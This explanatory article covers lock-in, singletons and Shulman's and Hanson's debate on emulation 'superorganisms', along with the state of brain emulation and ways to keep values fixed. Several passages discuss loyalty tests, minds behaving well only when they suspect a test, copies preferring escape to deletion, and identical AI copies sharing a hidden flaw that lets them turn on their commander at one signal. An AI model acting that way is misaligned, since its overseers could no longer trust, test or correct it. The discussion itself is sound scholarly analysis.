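# Stable Posthuman Civilisations and the Risk of Conflict Among Competing Groups

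## What is a stable posthuman civilisation?

A stable posthuman civilisation is a hypothetical future society whose members go far beyond present human limits in lifespan, mind or body, and whose basic values and institutions last for millions of years or longer. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have discussed the possibility since around 2000. No state, church or ideology has yet kept control permanently, because rulers die, heirs disagree, inventions disrupt existing institutions and foreigners invade. If a future society could remove these causes of change, whoever held power then might keep it indefinitely. States, companies or alliances competing beforehand would have far more to lose than in any past contest, and perhaps more to gain from a reliable peace.

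### Posthumans, digital minds and AGI

A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans whose lifespan, mind or body goes far beyond present human limits. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) defines a posthuman civilisation as a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater capacities and much longer lives than ours. His later *The Future of Humanity* (2007) defines the posthuman condition by people's circumstances instead. Either a population above a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years would be enough, even if nobody had altered human nature directly. Bostrom conceded that this definition was vague and arbitrary.

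This literature focuses mainly on digital minds, which are minds that run as software. One way to create one is emulation, which Bostrom calls uploading. Technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain with an array of microscopes, reconstruct its network of neurons from the images, add models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. If this succeeded, the program would have the original person's memory and personality. Emulation would not require a full theory of the brain, since a finer scan and more computing power can make up for gaps in neuroscience. The other way is to design a mind from scratch as an AI.

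Digital minds matter here because they need not age and are easy to copy. Bostrom estimates that making a copy would take minutes or hours, and the copy would have all the original's skills from the start. A family of copies might become a superorganism, a group of related digital minds whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. This definition follows *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), the fullest treatment of long-term stability so far. The paper assumes AI of roughly human ability and sets superintelligence aside because its argument depends only on delegation. Every institution in history has relied on people, whose own wishes differ from those of whoever gave the orders. With AGI, an institution could delegate every task necessary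 for its survival to artificial minds built to share its aims. Value drift, an unintended change over time in what an agent or institution aims at, could still undo the institution from within, unless exact copies and repeated checks against the original kept its aims from changing.

New technology is another source of upheaval, and it might run out. Technological maturity is the condition in which nearly every important technology that can be invented has been. The term comes from a 2013 paper by Bostrom on existential risk. *The Future of Humanity* gives the reasoning behind it as the "Technological Completion Conjecture", which is that if research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture could be false, since some technologies may be physically possible but too difficult to develop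 with any amount of effort. Research may also stop early. The conjecture doesn't cover what people would do with the capabilities.

### Singletons and existential risk

Several powers could share a stable world, but much of the debate concerns singletons, which are world orders with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, requires that this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

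A singleton is a broader idea than a world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. So would a moral code that spread to everyone because its followers favoured each other, if it coordinated their behaviour closely enough. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. A dominant power, meaning one group with uncontested military and economic superiority, is thus only one form a singleton could take. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

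Bostrom originally defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, how long a repressive regime lasts can determine whether it is an existential disaster, even if it is no crueller than a shorter-lived one. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as an endurable disaster, extremely horrible but one from which humanity could recover. His list of existential disasters included a stable, repressive world government that allowed only a small part of the good a posthuman world could contain.

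Stability is not necessarily bad. Finnveden and colleagues point out that liberal democracy or basic human rights may need some stability of this kind to survive in the long run, and that a society with no stable features would have no lasting defence against someone establishing a permanent tyranny.

### Competing accounts of lock-in

Writers on the subject use "lock-in" for an event that settles some important feature of the long-term future, but they disagree on what counts. The simplest definition is based on duration. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder of Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in risks, applies the word to any feature of the world that becomes stable for centuries, millennia or longer, and admits that this is a bit vague.

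In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that humanity loses its potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures", whether through extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, or a dystopia that nobody can leave. Lock-in, on his account, means that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change".

Defining lock-in as the impossibility of change requires a list of the relevant agents and the options open to each. Such a list is hard to draw up when a society contains minds designed to dislike certain changes. An AI guardian of a constitution, for example, might be physically able to rewrite it but designed never to want to, which makes it unclear whether rewriting is one of its options. Finnveden and colleagues therefore reject this definition and use one based on uncertainty. They consider a feature locked in at a particular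 time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards.

Finnveden and colleagues use probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations run their course, rather than guesses made today. This observer would still treat the weather and the genes of future people as chance. People today can therefore be unsure whether an institution is stable. Calling it "50% likely to be very stable" means there is a 50% chance that such an observer would expect it to last.

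Human extinction is a lock-in event by this standard. So is the departure of many independent colonising expeditions in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently impossible. Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. This lock-in need not last forever; a few million years would be enough if it substantially affected how well the future goes.

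The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows, but finds the word itself awkward, since "lock-in" suggests a room without a door. He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, and he looks for effects that meet these conditions:

- They could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way.
- They can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's own lifetime.
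- They change what one should expect about the value of the future, even the very distant future.

The accounts disagree about some cases. Suppose an ageless ruler of the whole world has made one religion compulsory, and she could abolish it by decree but never will. Taken literally, Ord's wording implies that the religion is not locked in, because she could end it. A defender could answer that change is impossible for everybody else, but this answer again requires a list of relevant agents. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, the religion was locked in once a well-informed observer could tell that she would not change her mind. MacAskill regards such rulers as among the central cases the concept should capture, but definitions that require escape to be impossible exclude them.

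Now suppose that the ruler is undecided. She may keep the religion, hand power to a parliament, or think the matter over for a thousand years. Under Ord's test, nothing is locked in, and under the uncertainty test, very little may be. MacAskill would still count her rise to power as a persistently path-dependent event, because it changes how likely different outcomes are even though it fixes none of them. A dictator may well want to entrench her rule, and she has less reason to reflect than people who must defend their views in open debate. He makes a similar point about the United States and China. If one of them became the world's sole leading power, its system of government might eventually change beyond recognition, but which country it had been could still matter a great deal in the far future.

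Both of the newer accounts have drawbacks. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that theirs applies equally to a rash ruler who freezes her current opinions and to a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. A defeated rival would care very much which of these it faced. MacAskill's third condition requires a judgement about which futures are better, which rivals often disagree about. He also accepts that there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable". For questions about rival groups, the uncertainty test is more practical because it can be applied without first deciding which group should win.

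### Five claims about the far future

Whether lock-in is possible at all depends on what kind of process history is. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish five claims about what will happen to intelligent life over millions or trillions of years:

- **Extinction.** Humanity will almost certainly die out within the next million years.
- **Evolution towards fitness.** Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life through the stars and rapidly shape it for maximum reproduction.
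- **Moral convergence.** Reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- **Permanent unpredictability.** At no point will anyone be able to foresee what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years.
- **Stability in any of many forms.** Many features of society could be made to last for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so that the long-term result depends on what happens early on.

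If any of the first three claims is true, the broad outcome is already settled and early struggles for power make little difference to it. If the future is permanently unpredictable, those struggles have no lasting effect that anyone could foresee. Only the last claim, which Finnveden and colleagues defend, makes the identity of the early winners decisive.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a stable civilisation is feasible, which is a weaker claim than a forecast. People might be able to build a permanent order and choose not to, and the paper accepts that one could reasonably argue that extinction, evolution or convergence is the probable outcome. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a society could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and invention altogether. They think a society could more likely than not last for trillions of years, if one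 leaves alien civilisations aside, and even on a cautious reading they put the probability at 20 per cent or more.

Finnveden and colleagues think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, partly for an arithmetical reason. Suppose that in any year a society has a small fixed chance *p* of entering a state that it will never leave. The chance that it is still in flux after *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in 100,000, the chance of remaining in flux for a million years is about one in 22,000. The argument fails if *p* falls towards zero fast enough. Bostrom adds the same proviso to his parallel argument that civilisation cannot keep collapsing and recovering for ever. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world where every stable state had become permanently improbable would already have stabilised in at least one respect.

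Moral convergence is harder to dismiss. If every society that thought hard enough about ethics reached much the same conclusions, only societies that refused to pursue some lines of thought could preserve a wide variety of values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this limits their thesis. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) treats evolution as a serious danger and argues that under some conditions only a singleton could prevent it from eliminating everything people care about.

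### Four outcomes for rival groups

The study of war supplies names for some of the difficulties that rivals would face on the way to a permanent order. A commitment problem is a situation in which a deal would suit both sides but fails because nobody could hold one of them to it later. A preventive war is one that an attacker starts now because it expects to be weaker later. In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own defence make the other feel threatened and arm in turn. Depending on how rivals deal with these, and on what technology allows, their contest could end in one of three ways, or never end at all:

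- One dominant power: a single state, company or alliance gains uncontested military and economic superiority. It then prevents every other group from catching up.
- A binding settlement: the rivals agree on terms and create a means of enforcement that none of them can later undo. MacAskill's example is a treaty between two countries whose military and police AI systems are all verifiably built to obey it.
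- A patchwork in which nobody can conquer: conditions are defence-dominant, which means that holding territory costs much less than taking it. Each group keeps what it had at the start, possibly including whole star systems, unless it chooses to trade or give it away.
- Unending competition: no group wins, no agreement holds and no possession is secure. The groups that are best at surviving and multiplying gradually displace the rest, whatever their members happen to value.

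## How could copied minds come to act as one group?

All four outcomes depend on how well each rival group holds together. Human groups rely on pay, law, loyalty and fear, which often fail because members have interests of their own. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that emulations could form far more unified groups, and that economic competition would push them to do so. His argument requires only that emulations do human work well enough to replace human workers, not that they be conscious.

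### Why wages would fall to the cost of hardware

Shulman begins with the labour market. Suppose a skilled emulation earns $50 an hour and its computer rents for $1 an hour. Anyone who makes another copy can keep most of the difference, so people make more copies. The copies compete for the same jobs, which lowers wages, and for the same computers, which raises rents. Copying stops being profitable when wages and rents meet, say at $2 an hour. Each emulation then earns just enough to pay for its own hardware and bandwidth.

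Shulman took this step from the economist Robin Hanson, who had been writing about emulations since 1994. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) is slightly more cautious. He estimates that once technicians have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to the resulting minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The emulated workers would be poor, but they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. Human wages for most jobs would fall below what a human needs to survive, although Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on the margins of the new economy.

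The argument assumes that people can copy minds freely. A government could forbid this, but Shulman doubts that a ban in one country would last. An economy run on emulations might double in size every few weeks, so a country that banned copying could soon be at the mercy of one that allowed it. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but thinks the surveillance required would be hard to manage.

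### What a group could gain by deleting its members

People lose working time to sleep, and their productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An emulation could save its state at regular intervals and later identify the state in which it worked best. A computer would run a fresh copy from that state for each short task and delete it afterwards. For longer projects, one copy would study the problem first, and copies made from a new snapshot of it would do the smaller jobs. Shulman thought this might raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. It would also mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds, and a mind that cared mainly about itself would rather escape than be deleted.

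A lineage of emulations that allowed experiments on its copies would pull further ahead with each generation. Teachers could try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Engineers could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so this work would be feasible only if the experimenters could delete their failures. Some discoveries would work only on the particular mind that was tested.

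The same methods could produce workers an employer or government can trust. A copy starts with all the motives of the saved state it came from. Examiners could give copies psychological tests, observe them in staged situations, inspect their software directly, and choose a state whose loyalties they were sure of. Experience would eventually change each copy's values, but members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted before their values changed much, and fresh copies of the tested state would replace them. Shulman imagined a government staffing its army, civil service and police this way, with perhaps one such copy for every other resident.

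Hanson describes a similar test. His emulations agree to spend some of their time in simulations they cannot tell apart from reality, so an emulation in an unusual situation suspects a test and behaves especially loyally. This is weaker than what Shulman needs, because it secures good behaviour only while the emulation thinks a test is likely.

Shared aims would also help with trade secrets. If an improved emulation copied itself without limit, it would drive its own wage down to subsistence and leave little profit to pay for further research. Patents and copyright could restrict copying, but such a worker would be more tempting to pirate than any program today. The members of a superorganism could choose not to multiply too fast, without relying on courts.

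### How a small edge could price out everyone else

Under perfect competition, an ordinary emulation's hourly earnings, *w*, equal the hourly rent of its hardware. If a group whose members accept deletion gets a fraction *e* more work out of each hour of computer time, it can pay up to (1 + *e*)*w* for hardware and still break even. It therefore keeps making copies until rents approach that level. An ordinary emulation still earns at most *w* but now owes nearly (1 + *e*)*w*. With a wage of $2 and an edge of 5 per cent, it falls almost ten cents short every hour. Even a very small *e* eventually leaves ordinary emulations unable to pay their rent, because they had no surplus to begin with.

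Hiring could have the same effect. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, point out that talent has little influence on how many children people have today. A top lawyer may have none, while a worker on the minimum wage has three. But an emulation's earnings could pay directly for more copies of it. If the best worker in a field were 0.1 per cent better than the runner-up, and let employers copy him as often as they liked, they might all choose him, which in a large profession could give him millions of times as many copies as the runner-up.

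The result is less extreme under more realistic assumptions. Shulman's argument applies only to emulations that depend on wages, so one that owned its computer could keep running itself. If wages stayed a few times higher than hardware costs, as Hanson's estimate allows, a self-interested emulation could also survive a rival that was 5 per cent more productive, but it would struggle against one that was several times as productive.

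Shulman expects countries to face the same pressure as individuals. Those that banned superorganisms would have to give up the ban or fall behind. A society of superorganisms might be more willing to accept enormous losses in war. He concludes that superorganisms would predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition.

### Why would a member agree to be deleted?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is "Relation R", not identity itself, and many people who have thought about personal identity agree. Relation R consists of direct psychological connections, such as memories, or overlapping chains of strong connections, as long as they have the right kind of cause. On this view, if a computer deletes an emulation tonight and restarts a copy saved last night, the loss is one day of experience. Shulman compares it to waking up with no memory of a night of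 carousing.

Shulman also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. He concedes that the survey asked only about a person's successor, whereas a deleted worker leaves behind something more like a sibling. This difference matters because the traveller's last thoughts continue in the new body, while nobody remembers the deleted worker's last hour.

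Members could also have reasons to act for the group that do not depend on a theory of identity. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects. Even a selfish emulation might want to make her descendants less selfish. If she is about to split into two copies and cares equally about both, the best outcome for her is that each copy cares as much about the other as about itself.

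Hanson expects emulations to regard a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, argues that this view is too easy because every such copy would be a fully aware person with its own identity, and that this could be a huge source of conflict. The economist Bryan Caplan complained on Econlib (2016) that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind".

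Shulman's argument can hold despite much of this disagreement, because it does not need most people to be willing. Employers could give candidates' copies many short tasks and keep only the candidates whose copies did not protest. Sotala and Valpola think such selection could leave a large part of humanity indifferent to preserving personal identity. But it would show only that the chosen minds accept deletion, not why. An emulation may accept it because she is devoted to the group, because she has made a bargain, or because she sees no alternative, and only devotion makes her part of a superorganism.

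### Hanson's case for contracts

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that emulations might form somewhat larger groups than humans do, but saw no reason to expect groups as large as a whole civilisation.

Hanson's first objection is that keeping values shared takes a lot of effort. To him, Shulman seems to imagine values as a small file that an engineer could copy into every part of a large system with no extra work. Hanson doubts that values separate so cleanly from the rest of a mind. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may shift along with their skills, and someone then has to find and remove the differences. He notes that a brain has more unified values than a family or a species, and a firm more than a nation. Even shared values do not guarantee good coordination.

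These comparisons are weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, because no species or firm has ever been able to copy an adult mind exactly and reset it every evening. Resetting would prevent much of the drift he describes, but it would also erase whatever the copy had learned, which is the basis of his next objection. Copies that do different jobs adapt in different ways, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If a group allows only brief copies of a single template, it must choose the mind that is best on average, which may be much worse at each job than a specialist would be. Shulman's method allows several specialist templates with a common ancestor, but each would have had different training, so examiners would have to check its loyalties again, and the work of keeping values aligned would return.

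Hanson also expects extreme loyalty to have mental drawbacks. Genetic and cultural evolution have been fitting human minds to close-knit teams for a very long time, yet people are still not perfectly loyal. Making them more loyal would therefore probably mean giving up something else, such as mental agility.

Finally, he argues that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains Shulman describes. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough food, and nobody had to make them devoted to a common cause. Emulations would have an advantage over farmers because they could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy. An emulation might accept that its copy will start with certain resources and end when the copy can no longer support itself. Emulations would need property law anyway to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them,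 and applying the same law among copies of one mind would take little extra effort.

This is Hanson's strongest point, because Shulman's definition of a superorganism combines accepting deletion with sharing aims, and a worker can do the first without the second. Contracts, however, require a court and someone to enforce its rulings, so they offer little protection against police who decide to ignore them. Shulman was especially interested in cases where formal law is weak or absent, including piracy, political action and treaties between states that distrust each other.

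In a note added to the post, Hanson also conceded that the workers in a given range of jobs would probably all be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that these copies would find it somewhat easier than strangers to agree on values. But he saw no reason for this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

### Clans of copies

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson instead expects all the copies of one original human to form a "clan". The 1,000 most productive clans would earn most of the wages, and each would go by a single name, such as "John". Hanson told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that most emulations would descend from just a few hundred people.

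Members trust their clan more than people today trust their families or an identical twin. The clan raises money, accepts legal liability, negotiates wages and takes part in politics as a unit, and it tries to keep its members from arguing or competing with one another. "Spurs", which are copies made at the start of a working day that retire or end by the end of it, do most of the work. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they might have learned from their tasks is lost. His society therefore deletes copies on a vast scale without having superorganisms of Shulman's kind.

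Hanson thinks clans would still cause political trouble, because favouritism within them would be a worse problem than family favouritism is now, and shifting coalitions of clans might dominate firms and cities. In another Overcoming Bias post, he compares clans to the extended families of farming societies, whose members cooperated closely. Industrial economies had to suppress these families because they discouraged people from moving, changing jobs and dealing fairly with outsiders. For the same reason, he expects firms and cities of emulations to avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

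If 1,000 clans shared all the wages in the world, the average clan would receive 0.1%, far too little to dominate everyone else. But a clan could be much stronger within one occupation. Sotala and Valpola cite Hanson's early suggestion that copies of a single person might fill much of a major profession such as contract law. If that profession were soldiering, the clan could have a large share of the world's weapons even if it earned only a small share of the wages.

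Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations. A ruler could run faster than her subjects and give the posts that require most trust to temporary copies of herself, called "spurs". She could also reassure a doubtful citizen without telling him a secret, by having her spur explain it to his spur inside a sealed computer, or "safe". The safe would let out only a yes or no before both spurs ended.

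### Merging minds

Sotala and Valpola consider a closer union, in which separate minds join into one. If two emulations ran on the same computer, linking a neuron in one to a neuron in the other might be no harder than linking two neurons in the same brain. They expect people to try something similar earlier with an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that gradually learns to work with the rest of it.

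Minds with different goals could form an alliance by merging. If one mind wanted to protect Finland's economic interests and another Sweden's, they could merge into a mind that cares about both, and neither could then betray the other. This would be a drastic solution to the commitment problem. But each side must first be sure that the other is honest, since an enemy could build a flawed mind and send it to join the group. The merger may also produce new preferences that neither side foresaw. For example, two communists might merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Sotala and Valpola leave open whether merged minds could later separate, which would make betrayal possible again.

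Partial merging could answer Hanson's objection about innovation. If specialists could pass on their memories and skills but not their values, a group could combine the experience of many different workers and keep its aims unchanged. Nobody knows whether this is possible, and Sotala and Valpola list it as an open question.

### Which of Shulman's steps survive?

Shulman and Hanson agree that if emulation were cheap and copying free, wages would fall towards the cost of hardware and short-lived copies would do much of the work. The training experiments also look sound, although copies under contract could take part in them as easily as members of a superorganism could.

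The weak step in the argument is from mass deletion to groups with a single purpose. Emulations gain an edge in bidding for hardware by being willing to be deleted on schedule, but a selfish emulation can agree to that in exchange for payment. Shared aims would add only the savings on writing and enforcing contracts, minus the cost of keeping everyone's values the same. Nobody has estimated either amount, and the balance probably differs from job to job. Research and management depend on learning, which frequent resets would destroy. Guarding, auditing and policing involve more routine, and one betrayal can be ruinous. A government might therefore staff its security services with a superorganism even if the rest of the economy consisted of ordinary firms and clans. That would matter to its rivals, since no ruler can keep power without soldiers and police.

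### The state of brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Nobody is close to emulating a human worker. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the problem. It distinguishes emulations, which reproduce a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, from simulations, which only match its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation, and would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out. The report's minimum standard for an emulation includes a complete and accurate wiring diagram, many cell types, interacting chemical signals, and connections that grow and disappear with experience. No existing model scores highly on every dimension the report rates.

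Researchers have complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a full map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. For mice and humans, the largest detailed reconstructions in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey cover about a cubic millimetre each. The human sample is less than a millionth of the brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells. Recording brain activity is even harder, and nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

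The most widely publicised model is a fruit fly from the start-up Eon Systems. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how the company connected an existing model of about 140,000 neurons to a simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual senses to the brain model and from there to the body. The fly walks towards food, cleans its antennae and eats. But the engineers chose by hand how some of the brain's signals control the body, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The new fly map prompted a wave of online demonstrations, including a fly playing a video game. In response, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find had no full loop from sensation to movement.

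Larger models exist, but they are less faithful. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which researchers ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, for about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of normal speed. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the 2025 report, explains that the Fudan team had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and used far fewer synapses than a real brain has.

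The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost between $7 billion and $21 billion. According to the Asimov Press essay, better microscopy, coloured protein labels for individual neurons and AI proofreading have made it possible to do this in about five years for $100 million. According to the same essay, the first human emulation is likely within the next few decades. Eon is much more optimistic about mice. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. A Stanford group hopes to build a digital twin of the human brain using data it will collect over five years, although The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin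 of human* (2026) notes doubts about its usefulness and feasibility.

Learning is a particularly serious gap for Shulman's argument. An emulation that cannot form memories could still do tasks its original already knew, but it could not study a new problem, and nobody could use it to compare training methods.

### Which steps carry over to AI?

Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. But AI systems already do a great deal of skilled work, while the best whole-brain models are still of worms, fish larvae and flies. If superorganisms appear, the first ones will probably consist of AI systems.

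Some of the steps Shulman describes are already ordinary practice. Companies run many copies of one AI model, often in teams that divide up a large job. Each copy starts from the same saved state and usually stops when its task is over. Developers also train many variants of a model, test them and discard the weaker ones. They can train a single successor on the results of many copies' work, which partly answers Hanson's objection about innovation. But the new training may change the successor's values, so developers have to test those again.

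The wage argument needs more revision, because AI systems do not currently live on wages or rent their own computers. Companies bid for the hardware, and competition between them pushes the price of AI work towards the cost of running the AI. In the revised argument, human workers take the place of Shulman's self-interested emulations, because they cannot accept less than a living income for long.

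Parfit's theory matters less for an AI, since it need not begin with a human fear of death. Hanson told Horgan that emulations would inherit their desires from human evolution, whereas programmers can write a program's desires into it explicitly. But developers shape today's leading systems through examples and feedback instead, and then have to work out from tests what the systems are aiming at.

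Identical copies of a model will act together only if someone gives them a common goal or if training has already given them one. For example, one copy may negotiate for a buyer while another, with the same dispositions but different instructions, negotiates for the seller. Whoever controls the model's training and instructions could therefore make a large number of copies act as one group.

With Shulman's loyalty tests, examiners could vet an entire army of identical copies by studying one soldier, because the result would apply to every copy in the same circumstances. But if they missed a flaw, every soldier would have it. Human conspirators have to find one another and risk exposure by an informer, whereas copies with the same hidden disposition might all turn on their commander at the same signal without ever communicating.

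## Could a digital society keep its values unchanged for millions of years?

A ruler who can copy a loyal mind still needs the copies to stay loyal, and in a permanent order they would have to want the same things after a million years. No human institution has kept its values for nearly that long. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Bryan Caplan's view that the succession of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Ageing may contribute less to this turnover than one would expect, since an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years without it. New technologies also favour new values: farming encouraged hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.

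### Storing values as whole minds

A written constitution doesn't preserve the judgement needed to apply it. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too little of their thinking for anyone to find out what they would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind that later generations can question. If emulation works, this could be a founder's own mind. If not, an AI could spend years discussing unusual cases with the founders until it understood what they meant by, say, "preserving democracy". It could also keep a large archive about them to help it predict their views on new questions.

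In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and stores copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in several places. Other AGIs handle daily enforcement and change as they learn, so the government regularly reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

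Emulating a society's founder would be an imperfect way to preserve its values. Two copies of one person may each care most about their own happiness and come into conflict. Human values also shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because this helped our ancestors to reproduce. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect newly designed minds to be more reliable, if the designers understand how training shapes the minds' goals.

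### Error correction and backups

The stored mind is a long string of bits, and hardware faults occasionally flip one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and go by the majority. According to the noisy-channel coding theorem, more efficient codes can make the chance of error in a sufficiently long message as small as desired while multiplying its length by only a small constant.

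Even the simple method can preserve data for a billion years with little chance of error. Suppose that a society stores one petabyte, which is 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and that each bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. The society keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day. A mistake becomes permanent only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 10 × (10<sup>−11</sup>)<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>−32</sup>. A billion years contain 3.65 × 10<sup>11</sup> days. Multiplying this probability by the number of bits and the number of days gives about a one in 34,000 chance that even one bit is wrong at the end.

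This calculation assumes that faults are independent, but an earthquake can destroy every copy in a building at once. The society would therefore keep complete backups in distant places and replace any that it lost. If each of five sites had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on a given day, and engineers restored it by the next day, the chance of all five failing on the same day even once in a billion years would be about 0.04 per cent. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the storage of a single copy. That would be a lot for everything a civilisation records, but little for a few founding minds. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase them.

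Running a mind is harder than storing it, because each operation uses the results of earlier ones and a single mistake can spread. The remedy, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, is to break the computation into steps, run each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. With *n* machines, the chance that the majority is wrong at any step falls exponentially, roughly as e<sup>−*cn*</sup> for some constant *c*. Over *w* operations, the total chance of error is at most about *w*e<sup>−*cn*</sup>. To keep this below a fixed limit, *n* only has to grow in proportion to log *w*, so the total work grows as *w* log *w*. Each thousandfold increase in the number of operations therefore requires the same number of extra machines.

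These methods need discrete numbers, which almost all AI systems already use. Error correction for quantum computers is less advanced, but Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible reason why an AGI would have to run on one.

### Drift through learning

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but a program running as written can still learn something that changes its aims. Human values seem to be spread across many intuitions and habits of thought, and an AGI's may be too, in which case there would be no separate file of goals to protect. Goals also depend on concepts whose meanings can change. For example, a guardian ordered to protect "persons" may have to revise its idea of a person when two minds merge.

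Finnveden and colleagues would therefore limit the power of any mind that has learned a great deal since its last thorough test. Minds that do routine work could be reset often to a tested state, as in Shulman's superorganisms, so examiners would only need to test short runs. Research takes longer, so engineers would look for the smallest change that gave a trusted mind the necessary skills, and then test the altered mind. While it worked, copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve every new design. These supervisors might not follow all the reasoning, but they could stop anything catastrophic.

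If the founding values are complicated, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a central body interpret them and that everyone else only follow its rulings. Guardians who each interpreted the values independently might slowly come to disagree and eventually fight. The central body could put a great deal of effort into each question, and guardians would ask it for guidance in unfamiliar cases. Because a central body could also go wrong, there might be several, which would have to agree before a ruling took effect.

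In the hardest cases, the institution would consult fresh copies of the original mind. Suppose the founders promised one vote to each person, and a citizen copies herself a million times before an election. The original mind has never considered this, so someone has to explain copying to it, and the explanation could sway its answer. The institution would therefore vary the explanation across many copies. Some would first hear the argument for treating all minds equally, and others would first hear about the danger of ballot stuffing. The copies would then compare their conclusions and could advise on what further copies should hear.

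If the copies' answers depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, the founding values would not settle the question. The institution might then choose a safe but imperfect option, such as temporarily giving the whole family of copies one vote. Another warning sign would be if a copy that had learned a great deal reached a conclusion that a less informed copy, given a fair summary, was sure the founders would never have allowed.

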